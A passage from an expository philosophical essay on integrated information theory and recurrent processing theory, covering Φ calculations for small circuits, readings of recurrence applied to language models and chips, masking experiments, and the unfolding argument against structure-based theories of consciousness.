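A network with positive φs usually contains smaller sets of units that also have positive φs, and it may belong to a larger one. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the set with the highest φs among overlapping sets is a complex, and only complexes are conscious. In a three-unit example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, one pair has a φs of 0.17, the whole network has 0.13, and one of the units in the pair has 0.04 by itself, so the pair is a complex and the whole network is not.

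After finding the set with the highest φs, we remove its units from the search and look for the next complex among the rest. We repeat this until we have divided everything into complexes that don't overlap. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, neither is definite in the way that IIT requires, so Marshall and colleagues disqualify both and continue the search.

This rule resolves the problem of the brain with one neuron left out, because at most one of the overlapping sets of neurons can be a complex. IIT's proponents justify the rule with the general principle about existence that "what exists is what exists the most". A critic could accept all the calculations up to this point and still reject that principle.

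### Distinctions, relations and Φ

φs determines where there is an experience, but not what it is like. For that, IIT examines every subset of units within the complex, from single units to the whole set. For each subset, we look for the units whose previous and next states it specifies most irreducibly, using calculations much like those for the whole system. If the subset specifies both a cause and an effect that partitions would weaken, and if these agree with the cause and effect states of the whole, it contributes a distinction. Each distinction has its own value, φd, which is the smaller of its values for cause and effect.

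Distinctions are related when their causes or effects involve the same units in the same states. To calculate the value of a relation, we divide each distinction's φd by the number of units its cause and effect cover, counting a unit twice if it appears in two different states. We then multiply by the number of units in the overlap and take the lowest result among the distinctions. A distinction can also be related to itself if its cause and effect overlap. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience, and Φ is the sum of their values.

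When both switches in the mutual pair are at 1, A specifies that B was and will be at 1, which gives a distinction worth 1 ibit. B specifies the same about A, which gives a second distinction worth 1 ibit. The two switches together add no further distinction, because we can separate A's influence on B from B's influence on A without loss. Each distinction has a cause and an effect that involve the same unit in the same state, so each also has a relation to itself worth 1 ibit. The two distinctions and two relations add up to a Φ of 4 ibits.

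If B instead takes the opposite of A's position while A still copies B, the system behaves like the ring counter when someone presses its button at every step. φs is still 2 ibits, because both connections are as reliable as before. But A being at 1 now implies that B was at 1 and will be at 0. A's cause and effect no longer match, and neither do B's, so both relations disappear and Φ falls to 2 ibits.

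Larger networks can have very different values of Φ even when they have the same number of units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes a ring of six slightly noisy units, each copying the one before it, in which only single units contribute distinctions. Its φs is 1.74 ibits and its Φ is 7.65 ibits. In a more densely connected network of six units with different rules, 27 of the 63 possible subsets contribute distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations connect them, and Φ is 11,452 ibits. The paper suggests that much of the cerebral cortex, particularly towards the back of the brain, has a similar lattice-like organization and is therefore a plausible location for human consciousness.

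### Three circuits that count coins

The same paper uses three small circuits to show that systems can behave alike and still differ in Φ. Each circuit could control a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each has three two-state units, plus an input that registers coins and an output that operates the gate. Every coin moves the circuit one step around a cycle of eight overall states, and it stays in that state until the next coin.

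The circuits are input-output equivalent and whole-state equivalent. They differ in how their units depend on one another, and therefore in which pattern of 0s and 1s represents each count. All three go from 000 to 100 to 010, but their full sequences differ. Each circuit was analysed in state 100, which follows the first coin.

| Circuit | φs (ibits) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | One three-unit complex with Φ = 21.01 |
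| Second | 2 | One three-unit complex with Φ = 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | Three separate complexes, each with low Φ |

The first two circuits are equally integrated, but the first has six distinctions and many relations, while the second has fewer of both. In the third, one unit affects the other two without being affected by them, so the circuit as a whole is reducible for the same reason as the one-way pair. IIT implies that no two of these circuits are alike in experience.

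In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that examples of this kind challenge computational functionalism. They conflict with a version that defines a computation as an input-output function or a sequence of overall states. But a functionalist who defines computations by CSAs would agree that the three circuits perform different computations, because their parts interact differently. For the same reason, the examples don't conflict with organizational invariance.

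The circuits illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether one tollbooth experiences more than another.

### How much depends on the TPM

A TPM for separate units has the same form as a CSA, except that its rules can give probabilities instead of a single definite result. CSAs also represent inputs explicitly, whereas IIT treats the sources of those inputs as background conditions unless they belong to the system under study.

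Once we have fixed the units, everything IIT calculates follows from the TPM and the current state. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that the analysis gives "no additional role for intrinsic physical properties or laws of nature". If we rebuild the mutual pair with transistors instead of relays, and the transistors are its units, φs is still 2 and Φ is still 4. To this extent, IIT implies its own version of organizational invariance.

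The condition about units matters, though, for two reasons. One is that adding an intermediary changes the TPM. Suppose we put a third switch, M, on the connection from A to B, so that M copies A and B copies M. B still depends on A, but one step later, and the new system is component equivalent to the old one if we ignore M. In IIT, however, M counts as a unit. With all three switches at 1, there are now three distinctions of 1 ibit each and three relations of half an ibit each, so Φ is 4.5 instead of 4.

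The other reason is that a new material might introduce new units. A silicon chip that replaces a neuron could have the same effects on its neighbours, but it would contain thousands of transistors with a TPM of their own. A neuron-level match between the original and the copy settles the question for IIT only if the neurons and their replacements are the right units. IIT's negative conclusion about a computer simulating a small network depends on this condition.

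### Units made of smaller units

IIT allows units to have parts. Such a unit, called a macro unit, is a group of smaller units and a rule that translates their joint state into a single state of the group. For example, we might treat two switches as one unit that is on when both are on, and off otherwise. A neuron could likewise be a macro unit made of molecules.

States and time steps can also be coarse or fine. In an example from the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a neuron has either two states, firing or not firing within a tenth of a second, or 256 states, one for each number of spikes from 0 to 255.

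Without restrictions, some choices of groups could create integration where there was none. IIT therefore requires a macro unit to be "maximally irreducible within", which means that its parts, treated as a candidate system, must have a higher φs than any system built from only some of them. The mutual pair meets this condition because its φs is 2 ibits and neither switch affects itself when considered alone. The one-way pair fails because its φs is zero. A chip with purely one-way wiring inside would also fail, even if it responded to every signal exactly as a neuron does.

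A macro unit doesn't have to be a complex, and it may belong to a larger system with a higher φs than its own. Many sets of units may meet the condition, and under IIT, the correct set is the one that gives the larger system the highest φs. To find it, one would start with the smallest units, test possible groups of them, then test groups of those groups, and continue until no other set gives a higher φs.

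Noise and redundancy reduce intrinsic information, so a description in terms of coarser units can give a higher φs than one in terms of finer units. This may happen when each part of a group is unreliable but the group as a whole behaves predictably. Albantakis reports that researchers have demonstrated this in small networks.

IIT therefore answers the question of grain that Chalmers's behaviour clause leaves open. It selects the level of detail at which the system has the greatest irreducible causal power over itself, rather than the level that explains what the system can do. In principle this gives a single answer, apart from ties, but it is much less clear whether anyone could find that answer for a brain.

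### Problems with the measure

In *Integrated information theory*, Adam Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. In many coarse descriptions, though, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the TPM is not uniquely specified. Because IIT has to compare all possible grains, a single grain of this kind is enough to cause the problem.

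Kanai and Ma's two-part machine can illustrate the problem. If its input stays at 0, x and y swap values at every step. Suppose we treat the two parts as one macro unit whose state is the value of y. Its next state is then the current value of x, which is the value y had one step ago. The unit's next state therefore depends on its previous state rather than its current one, so no table of current and next states can describe how it behaves.

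IIT's proponents can reply that they start from a complete description of the smallest units, whose present state does determine the probabilities of the next. They could then derive a transition probability matrix for the macro unit by giving equal weight to all the finer states it might be in. In this example, that would make y's two possible next values equally likely, although the machine is perfectly predictable. Barrett and colleagues consider a related remedy, giving equal weight to all possible past histories, and object that the results do not always converge as the histories get longer. They suspect that IIT may have to stop relying on past and future states altogether, which would reduce the role of causal mechanisms in the theory.

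Critics point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Researchers have applied the formulas only to networks of a few idealized units that are assumed to have no smaller parts. The IIT 4.0 paper concedes that a full calculation for a realistic system is infeasible, because the numbers of possible systems, partitions, distinctions and grains multiply together. Albantakis replies that simple models have been useful throughout science. Physicists learned about magnetism from the Ising model, in which each particle has two states and interacts only with its neighbours. In the same way, small networks suggest why the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to experience despite its huge number of neurons: its wiring is modular and mostly one-way. That is a reasonable defence of using small networks to work out what IIT implies, but it doesn't answer the objection that the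 theory may imply nothing definite about a brain.

To calculate the perturbational complexity index, the best-known measure inspired by IIT, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts. Barrett and colleagues regard it as a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the possible error. They add that these results fit weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, equally well. The results therefore give little support to the detailed rules IIT uses to distinguish one circuit from another.

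IIT 4.0 says that some of those rules, including the treatment of background conditions and the resolution of ties, remain open to revision. Even the mutual pair depends on a rule for ties, since without it φs could be either 1 or 2. Between the January 2023 preprint and the version published that October, the reported Φ of the dense six-unit network rose from 6,747 to 11,452 ibits, though the values for the first two coin-counting circuits stayed the same.

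The meaning of a high Φ is also uncertain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that the Φ of a simple grid of logic gates would increase without limit as the grid grew, which seems absurd if Φ is the amount of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues respond that an idle grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, however high its Φ, and that a single number cannot capture everything we mean by a level of consciousness. If they are right, the Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64 show that two coin counters have different cause-effect structures, but not that one is nearly six times as conscious as the other.

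A more basic difficulty is that IIT assumes discrete units with a finite number of states, while the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, varies continuously, and all its possible values can be given equal weight only if they fall within definite limits. The IIT 4.0 paper lists this assumption among the ways the theory might turn out to be wrong, and Albantakis mentions extensions of the formalism to quantum systems.

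Barrett and colleagues suggest reformulating the theory for fields, with the brain's electromagnetic field as the physical basis of experience and neurons shaping that field. Unlike the original, this version might make experience depend on what a system is made of, because a silicon copy that reproduced every signal between neurons could still produce a different field, and so perhaps a different experience.

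## What recurrent processing theory requires

Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory (RPT) to explain why we see some of the images our brains process and not others. He describes recurrence in terms of neurons and visual areas, without formulas like IIT's, so anyone who wants to apply the theory to a machine has to decide which features of the brain's feedback matter for consciousness.

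### The sweep and the loop

As Lamme explains in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), signals from a new image travel up through the visual cortex at about 10 milliseconds per level and reach the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. During this first sweep, some neurons respond selectively to motion, depth or colour, some respond only to faces, and the brain even prepares possible movements. But the sweep doesn't seem to produce experience. If a second image, called a mask, follows quickly enough, people can't tell whether the first image appeared at all, even though it briefly activates neurons in the primary visual cortex and in areas that recognize objects and control movement.

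The feedback that follows, together with signals between neighbouring neurons in the same area, lets the brain group features that belong together and separate a figure from its background. This exchange of signals sometimes stays within the visual cortex. When it extends to frontal and parietal areas involved in attention and report, people can say what they see. Lamme claims, controversially, that exchange within the visual cortex is enough for experience, even in someone who reports seeing nothing.

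Lamme discusses an experiment that seems at first to refute this. Participants looked for white vowels in a stream of black and white letters, while squares of contrasting texture sometimes appeared in the background. Half of them later said they hadn't seen any squares, although brain recordings showed that the squares had produced recurrent activity among these participants' visual areas. Lamme replies that they may have seen the squares and forgotten them. A report depends on memory and attention as well as experience, so the lack of a report doesn't show that there was no experience.

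Since reports can't settle the matter, Lamme turns to evidence from the brain. Masked images can activate frontal neurons without producing experience, so he infers that recurrence is what matters, not the frontal areas. But masking shows only that frontal activity isn't sufficient by itself. Experience might still require both recurrence and frontal involvement. Global workspace theorists, who think information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, could accept all of Lamme's evidence on masking.

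Lamme also points out that recurrence keeps the neurons on both sides of a connection active at the same time. According to Hebb's rule, this strengthens the connection, so recurrent processing changes the brain in a lasting way, whereas a feedforward sweep does not. He suggests defining consciousness as recurrent processing, but presents this as one proposal that neuroscientists should compare with others.

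### Three readings of recurrence

Suppose a tiny visual system has a lower unit and a higher unit. The lower unit comes on if there was a flash or the higher unit was on at the previous step. The higher unit copies the lower one. After a single flash, the lower unit comes on, then the higher unit, and then the lower unit again, although the flash is over.

We could build this system in at least three ways. We could wire two physical units in a loop. We could build a feedforward version with a new pair of units for each step, so that three steps take six units and no unit affects its own later state. Or we could store the two values in a computer's memory and have a processor update them.

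**The algorithmic reading** requires only that a computation reuse its earlier results, which all three versions do. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Science of Consciousness*, count a feedforward network as algorithmically recurrent if each layer applies the same operation to the previous layer's output.

Input-output equivalence isn't enough to preserve recurrence in this sense, because a lookup table can give the same answers without reusing anything. Whole-state equivalence is enough if recurrence only requires each state to depend on the one before. But by that standard, a dial that steps through four positions is recurrent, although it has no higher and lower levels to exchange signals. To preserve Lamme's loop, a copy needs component equivalence between the variables in the computation, whatever hardware holds them.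 This requirement is a form of computational functionalism, and it is looser than Chalmers's formal definition, which gives each component its own physical region. In the feedforward version, the lower unit's role moves to new hardware at every step.

**The architectural reading** requires physical parts that feed back to one another. The two-unit loop has such parts and the feedforward version does not, even though both carry out the same computation. Butlin and colleagues call this physical feedback "implementational recurrence". Chandaria and colleagues call the version of the theory that requires it "ICS-RPT", short for an intrinsic causal-structure reading of RPT.

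Component equivalence between lasting physical parts preserves this kind of recurrence, at least if the copy doesn't rely on intermediaries. The architectural reading is functionalist in the broad sense, since the parts can be made of anything. However, it conflicts with computational functionalism.

**The biological reading** requires particular mechanisms at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Lamme suggested in 2010 that there could be a "fundamental neural difference" between feedforward and recurrent processing, and that we should expect consciousness to accompany a basic neural mechanism. The NMDA receptor is a natural candidate. It helps strengthen synapses, and Lamme lists it among the mechanisms that sustain recurrence.

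Butlin and colleagues set this reading aside because an artificial system could not be conscious if consciousness required a particular biological mechanism. But whether the reading excludes artificial systems depends on why the mechanism is necessary. If the receptor matters because it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, an electronic connection could do the same. The view would then be a finer-grained functionalism that includes how connections change as well as how signals pass along them. Component equivalence would preserve consciousness as long as the components included those changeable connections. If the receptor itself is essential, the view is not functionalist, and no equivalence that ignores material is enough to preserve consciousness.

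Lamme's own opinion doesn't determine which reading is correct. In personal communication with Butlin and colleagues, he suggested that RPT could take either the algorithmic or the biological form. Doerig and colleagues interpret RPT architecturally and criticize it on that basis.

RPT can also be read more modestly, as explaining only what makes vision conscious in a creature that already meets certain background conditions. Butlin and colleagues find this reading reasonable, partly because it is doubtful that a piece of visual cortex kept active in a dish would see anything. If this reading is right, we can infer very little from recurrence in a machine until we know what the background conditions are.

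### Choosing a reading for AI

Butlin and colleagues use theories of consciousness to derive "indicator properties", features that make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. They take two from RPT. The first is that the system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence. The second is that these modules produce organized, integrated perceptual representations, such as a scene with objects in front of a background.

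Their choice of the algorithmic reading is mostly practical. They adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, and engineers usually simulate neural networks without giving each artificial neuron its own piece of hardware. An indicator that required physical loops would therefore be less useful for assessing current AI. These are sensible reasons for a checklist, but they aren't evidence that algorithmic recurrence makes human vision conscious.

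Butlin and colleagues have a separate argument for the first indicator. To experience a bird flying from one perch to another, a system must retain some information about where the bird was and use it in processing where the bird is now. This holds even if our experience is a rapid series of still snapshots, since each snapshot would have to represent the bird as moving. The argument supports only algorithmic recurrence, because it makes no difference where or how the system stores the information. They admit that many AI systems already meet this condition, and that meeting it may not make consciousness much more likely by itself.

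Chandaria and colleagues, who allow both the algorithmic and the architectural reading, assess machines separately under each.

### Language models and ordinary chips

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes information through its layers in one direction, then adds the token to the text and uses the longer text to produce the next one. The readings give different results for this process and for a recurrent network running on an ordinary chip.

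| Reading | Language model generating text | Recurrent network on an ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Recurrent, but only in a thin sense | Recurrent |
| Architectural | Not recurrent by the standard of Chandaria and colleagues | Depends on whether a processor can be part of the loop |
| Biological | Not recurrent | Not recurrent, unless simulated changes in connections count |

The language model does reuse its earlier results, but Chandaria and colleagues call this a very shallow form of iteration, and the model's design supports that description. The model can use stored results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so the upper layers can influence the lower ones only through the chosen token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each choice carries less than 17 bits of information, however rich the activity that led to it.

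In Lamme's theory, higher areas change how lower areas respond to the same image. A language model's loop is more like a person rereading a sentence they have just written. The loop also runs through the whole model rather than through an input module, and a model that handles only text has no visual scene to organize. So the model meets the loosest version of the algorithmic reading, but it does not clearly meet either of the indicators that Butlin and colleagues derive from RPT.

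Chandaria and colleagues add a complication from a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues. Language models appear to have a small set of internal representations that many later layers use during a single pass, with the depth of the network taking the place of time. A feedforward pass might therefore perform some of the functions that theorists usually attribute to loops. But different layers normally perform different operations, so this isn't algorithmic recurrence as Butlin and colleagues define it, nor does it involve physical feedback.

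The architectural reading is harder to apply, because ordinary chips contain many physical loops. A common type of memory cell, for example, has two inverters that hold each other in their current states. These loops exist even when the chip runs a purely feedforward network. If any physical loop were enough, almost every computer would meet the requirement, whatever program it ran. The loop therefore has to connect the parts that carry the relevant information, such as those that register edges and those that register whole objects.

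When a chip runs our two-unit network, the memory locations for the two units affect each other only through the processor, so the loop is still there if we allow intermediaries. Chandaria and colleagues don't allow them. They require physical components to causally influence each other at the same time, and they say an ordinary processor replaces this with a sequence of scheduled steps. They think neuromorphic hardware is more likely to meet the requirement.

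Signals between visual areas also take time to travel, so the areas' interaction is not strictly simultaneous. Each area responds to what another was doing a few milliseconds earlier. The clearer difference is that neurons all keep working at once, while a simple processor updates its stored values one after another. RPT gives no reason why that difference should matter to experience. IIT at least has a rule for deciding which physical units count.

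On the biological reading, a language model does not meet the requirement even if only the mechanism's role matters, because its connections normally stay fixed while it generates text. A recurrent network could include a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together, but whether this would count on an ordinary chip depends on the same question about intermediaries.

### Experiments on feedback and awareness

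The best-known evidence for RPT comes from masking. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* (2021) describes an experiment that recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques while the animals looked for a figure whose lines ran at a different angle from those in the background. A mask followed after various delays. At intermediate delays, the mask weakened the neurons' extra response to the figure but left their response to the angle of the lines intact. The animals moved their eyes to show that they had found the figure, and their success depended more closely on the extra response than on the response to angle.

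As in the experiments on people, the extra response comes late enough for feedback to explain it. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (2014), a review of this research, reports that the response depends on signals from higher areas. Lamme cites similar evidence from magnetic stimulation. A pulse over the visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after an image appears can stop people from seeing it, but pulses to higher areas have to come earlier to do so. We would expect this timing if signals go up to the higher areas and then come back.

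In a more recent experiment, people still performed well above chance when a mask interfered with this return signal. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) used 24 photographs of everyday objects, with 31 people in sessions that recorded electrical activity from the scalp and 27 in sessions with a brain scanner. A mask followed each photograph after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. In the electrical sessions, where guessing would give 50%, participants were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. In the scanner, their sensitivity score was 2.01 with the early mask and 4.53 with the late one, where guessing would give zero.

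People did worse with the early mask but still far better than chance. This fits Lamme's view that the first sweep extracts a great deal of information. The result doesn't show how much they experienced, because people can sometimes answer correctly about an image they say they didn't see.

Masking may work without blocking feedback, and *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) describes two ways it could. The mask's signals might travel along a faster pathway and disrupt the target's slower signals, which would involve only feedforward processing. Or neurons that respond to the mask might inhibit neighbouring neurons that respond to the target, which is recurrent but doesn't require feedback from higher areas. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* (2023) argues against the feedforward explanation for masks that surround a target without covering it. Such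 masks work best about 100 milliseconds after the target and don't work if the two appear together.

Lamme himself also raises the possibility that prolonged activity in higher areas is sufficient for experience and that feedback merely sustains this activity. Recurrence goes along with such activity, and the visibility of a masked face correlates strongly with how long face-selective neurons stay active. He proposes testing the idea by using magnetic pulses to interrupt the feedback while recording from those neurons.

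A large experiment on rival theories provides some indirect evidence. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, worked with supporters of both theories, who agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the team recorded brain activity in 256 participants using three methods and did not find the sustained synchronization within posterior cortex that IIT's supporters had predicted.

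This result counts more directly against IIT's prediction than against Lamme's claim about feedback, because RPT was not one of the theories under test and two areas can send signals back and forth without their activity staying synchronized. It is still a difficulty for the view that visual experience depends on a continuous exchange among areas at the back of the brain.

Even much stronger evidence for feedback would not rule out any of the three readings, because the three kinds of recurrence occur together in an intact brain. When a higher visual area sends signals back to a lower one, the brain reuses an earlier result, neurons physically act back on one another, and the synapses between them undergo their usual chemical changes. A mask or magnetic pulse that interrupts one of these also interrupts the others.

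If NMDA receptors help to sustain recurrent processing, as Lamme thinks, a drug that blocked them would also weaken the loop, so it could not isolate the biological reading. To separate the algorithmic reading from the architectural one, we would need a system that carried out the same computation without the physical feedback, which means replacing at least part of the brain with something built differently. Doerig and colleagues argue that if the replacement left every report unchanged, no experiment could show whether the experience had changed.

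## Feedforward copies of recurrent systems

A large enough network without loops can, for a limited time, reproduce the behaviour of any network with loops. Doerig and colleagues base the unfolding argument on this fact. They conclude that theories on which a system's wiring determines whether it is conscious, including IIT and RPT, are either false or untestable.

### The unfolding argument

The argument has four premises:

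1. Science relies on physical measurements, and the science of consciousness relies on measurements based on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't assume from the start that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

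Suppose people in a masking experiment report seeing a figure only when feedback reaches their primary visual cortex, as RPT predicts. By the second premise, some feedforward system would give the same reports about the same images. If we trust its reports, it sees the figure without feedback, and RPT is false. If we dismiss its reports because it has no feedback, we are using RPT to interpret the evidence for it.

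The second premise relies on theorems that large enough recurrent and feedforward networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Doerig and colleagues add that stimulating the brain directly makes no difference, since a magnetic pulse or a current from an electrode is just another input.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the brain areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still talk about enjoying the sound of rain and give the same answers as before in every hearing experiment. They then extend the example to a whole "feedforward brain" that behaves exactly like a human one.

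They also describe how to raise Φ without changing behaviour. They insert a device with a very high Φ and a reversible effect on the signal into a feedforward network, then add another feedforward network that undoes the effect. The output is the same, but the system now contains a complex with a high Φ. With a suitable device, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

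Doerig and colleagues accept that recurrence may be a good sign of consciousness in humans. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones to do the same job, and space in the skull is limited. They think this explains why brains are recurrent but gives us no reason to identify consciousness with recurrence.

### Unfolding the two-part machine

Kanai and Ma unfold their small machine, in which x copies y, y becomes x XOR u, and the output is x. Like the feedforward version of the tiny visual system, a copy unfolded over T steps has a new pair of nodes for each step. The nodes x0 and y0 hold the starting state. Each pair and the next input determine the next pair, up to xT and yT, and the x node in each new pair gives the output for that step.

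The original has two nodes, and a copy that covers T steps has 2(T + 1), so three steps take eight nodes and a thousand take 2,002. If we unfolded a brain of a hundred billion neurons in steps of a millisecond, each second of behaviour would require another hundred trillion units. A lookup table would grow even faster, roughly doubling in size with every additional binary input.

After step T, the copy has no more nodes and stops working, so it is input-output equivalent to the original only for sequences of up to T inputs. This limit barely weakens the argument, because we can always choose a T longer than a given experiment or a human life.

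The two systems behave differently when we intervene on their parts. Suppose both start at (0, 0) and the input is always 1. The table gives the output at each step in three cases.

| Step | Either system, undisturbed | Loop, with y held at 0 from step 1 | Copy, with only y1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Holding y at 0 is one intervention on one part of the loop. To get the same result from the copy, we have to set y1 and y2 separately, and matching an intervention that lasts a thousand steps would require a thousand settings. A brief intervention is easier to match. If we set y to 0 only at step 1, the loop gives the outputs in the last column.

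Kanai and Ma conclude that the copy has the same input-output behaviour as the original but not the same internal organization. In the original loop, one lasting part plays the role of y throughout, while in the copy a different node plays it at each step. The copy is therefore not component equivalent to the original if components must be lasting physical parts.

The example also casts doubt on the claim that brain stimulation is just another input, because a copy can respond to every sound as the original does and still respond differently to an electrode. An engineer could give the copy an extra input that holds all the y nodes at 0 at once, but would have to plan for that intervention in advance.

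### Copies of the same size

A defender of IIT could object that a huge copy with a limited lifespan is not a fair match for the original. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe copies that have as many parts as the original, run indefinitely, and go through matching overall states, yet have a Φ of zero.

The rewired version of the two-part machine, with parts p and q, is a copy of this kind. If we fix the input at 0, the original machine is just the mutual pair, with a φs of 2 ibits, while the rewired machine has a φs of zero because p has no effect on q.

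Hanson and Walker have a general method for finding such copies. They divide the original's overall states into two equal groups so that any two states in the same group always lead to states that share a group. The copy's first part records which group the system is in, so its next value depends only on its present value and any input. They then divide each group in half in the same way, and the second part records which half the system is in. Its next value may depend on the first part, but not on any later part. They continue until each state has its own combination of values.

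One of their examples is a pair of switches that each depend on both. The first comes on if both were on (an AND gate), and the second comes on if either was on (an OR gate). The only state that changes is 10, which becomes 01, so whether the switches differ never changes. The first part of the copy records whether they differ, so it only has to repeat its own previous state. The second part comes on if either part of the copy was on.

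Hanson and Walker later applied the method to tollbooths that lift a barrier after eight coins, in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). They designed two circuits, each with three memory components of the same kind. For the first, they randomly assigned patterns of 0s and 1s to the eight coin counts, and the resulting circuit had feedback and a positive Φ in every state. For the second, they chose the patterns so that the first component flips with every coin, the second flips if the first was on, and the third flips if both of the others were on, which gave a circuit with zero Φ in every state.

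These circuits are feedforward in a weaker sense than an unfolded network is. They have no loops between parts, but each part can depend on its own previous value, which lets them run indefinitely. Hanson and Walker used an earlier version of IIT, in which no such circuit is conscious. In the current version, φs for the whole circuit is still zero, but a single part that affects itself can be a tiny complex, as in the third coin-counting circuit described earlier.

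Not every system has a feedforward copy of the same size, and Hanson and Walker know of no way to tell in advance which ones do. For systems that don't, they appeal to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which guarantees a larger feedforward copy. Several states of this copy may correspond to one state of the original.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because some of the copy's parts may need more than two states. Suppose we try to build a machine that counts repeatedly to three, using only two-state switches with no loops between them. The first switch either stays the same or repeats every two steps, and each further switch can only preserve or double the length of the cycle, so the length is always a power of two and never three. We need a part with at least three states, and if we build that part from two-state switches, they have to form a loop. We can still unfold the machine into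 layers, but the copy will eventually run out of them.

| Type of copy | Input-output equivalent? | Whole-state equivalent? | Component equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded over T steps | Yes, for up to T inputs | No, though several of its states can correspond to one of the original's for T steps | No |
| Rewired, same size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Larger Krohn–Rhodes copy | Yes | Only if several of its states can correspond to one of the original's | No |
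| Lookup table | Yes, for the histories it covers | No | No |

### A relabelling or a real difference

Hanson and Walker argue that the two tollbooths differ only in which binary labels stand for which counts. They see no reason for this difference to affect experience, so they propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same result for all systems whose overall states follow the same pattern.

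But the labels are physical states of the components, and changing them requires different wiring. We can detect the difference in the two-part machine by jamming a switch. Holding x at 0 changes y's later values, while holding p at 0 has no effect on q. The systems are therefore physically different even though their undisturbed behaviour matches. Whether that difference matters to experience is an open question.

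The proposal also has a serious drawback, because it would have to give the two-part machine the same score as a four-position dial that can follow the same pattern of overall states. More generally, Chalmers's argument about dials and input records implies that whole-state equivalence comes very close to behaviourism. A theory that follows Hanson and Walker's rule avoids their objection by ignoring how the parts of a system interact, which many functionalists consider important.

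The rule doesn't follow from Hanson and Walker's evidence either. They argue that IIT is false if we judge the tollbooths' experiences from their behaviour, and that we assume what the theory predicts if we judge from their circuits. This shows only that we can't test IIT by comparing tollbooths. Nobody has independent evidence that either tollbooth is conscious, or that their experiences are alike.

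### Memory and plasticity

Some critics reject the second premise. They point out that a recurrent network's output depends on its present state as well as its input, and that its activity can continue without input, as a brain's does during a dream. A feedforward network that only turns each input into an output can't do this.

An unfolded copy can reproduce the original's behaviour, but only for a limited time. Its first layer holds the original's starting state, and each later layer holds the next state. If we start the two-part machine at (0, 1) and leave the input at 0, its parts swap values at every step, and the values in the copy swap from each layer to the next. The objection therefore works against the claim that a feedforward copy could match the original indefinitely, but not against the claim that it could match a person through any given experiment.

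Another objection is that rapid plasticity, in which connections change quickly with use, breaks the functional equivalence between recurrent networks and their unfolded copies. O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger offer mathematical proofs of this in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2025). Schurger also co-wrote the original argument.

This seriously limits copies whose connections are fixed in advance. It doesn't rule out every feedforward copy, because we can treat the strength of a connection as another part of the system. If a connection in the two-part machine changed strength in response to x and y, we could add a node at each step to hold the current strength, and the next layer could use that value. The copy would then have 3(T + 1) nodes instead of 2(T + 1). Plasticity therefore requires a larger copy and shows that the standard method of unfolding is incomplete, but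 it doesn't prevent a feedforward system from matching a recurrent one over a finite period.

### Brain measurements and reports

Most of the philosophical criticism concerns the fourth premise. Critics argue that researchers can use brain measurements to test a theory without assuming it is true. For example, they could weaken the feedback to a visual area with a magnetic pulse and check whether this changes what people see. If people still saw normally without the feedback, that would count against RPT.

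Such experiments are not circular, and they can refute a claim about human brains. Showing that the loop itself matters is harder, because the pulse also disrupts the computation the loop carries out. Replacing the loop with a feedforward circuit that did the same job would just repeat the implant case.

Another objection is that the premises rule out far too much. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalize the unfolding argument into the substitution argument. Many systems give the same reports but differ inside. If a theory's predictions depend on those internal differences, we can swap one system for another and change the prediction without changing the reports. At least one prediction must then conflict with what we infer from the reports. They conclude that, given the usual reliance on reports, most current theories of consciousness are already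 false. They attribute this to how the field tests theories rather than to each theory separately.

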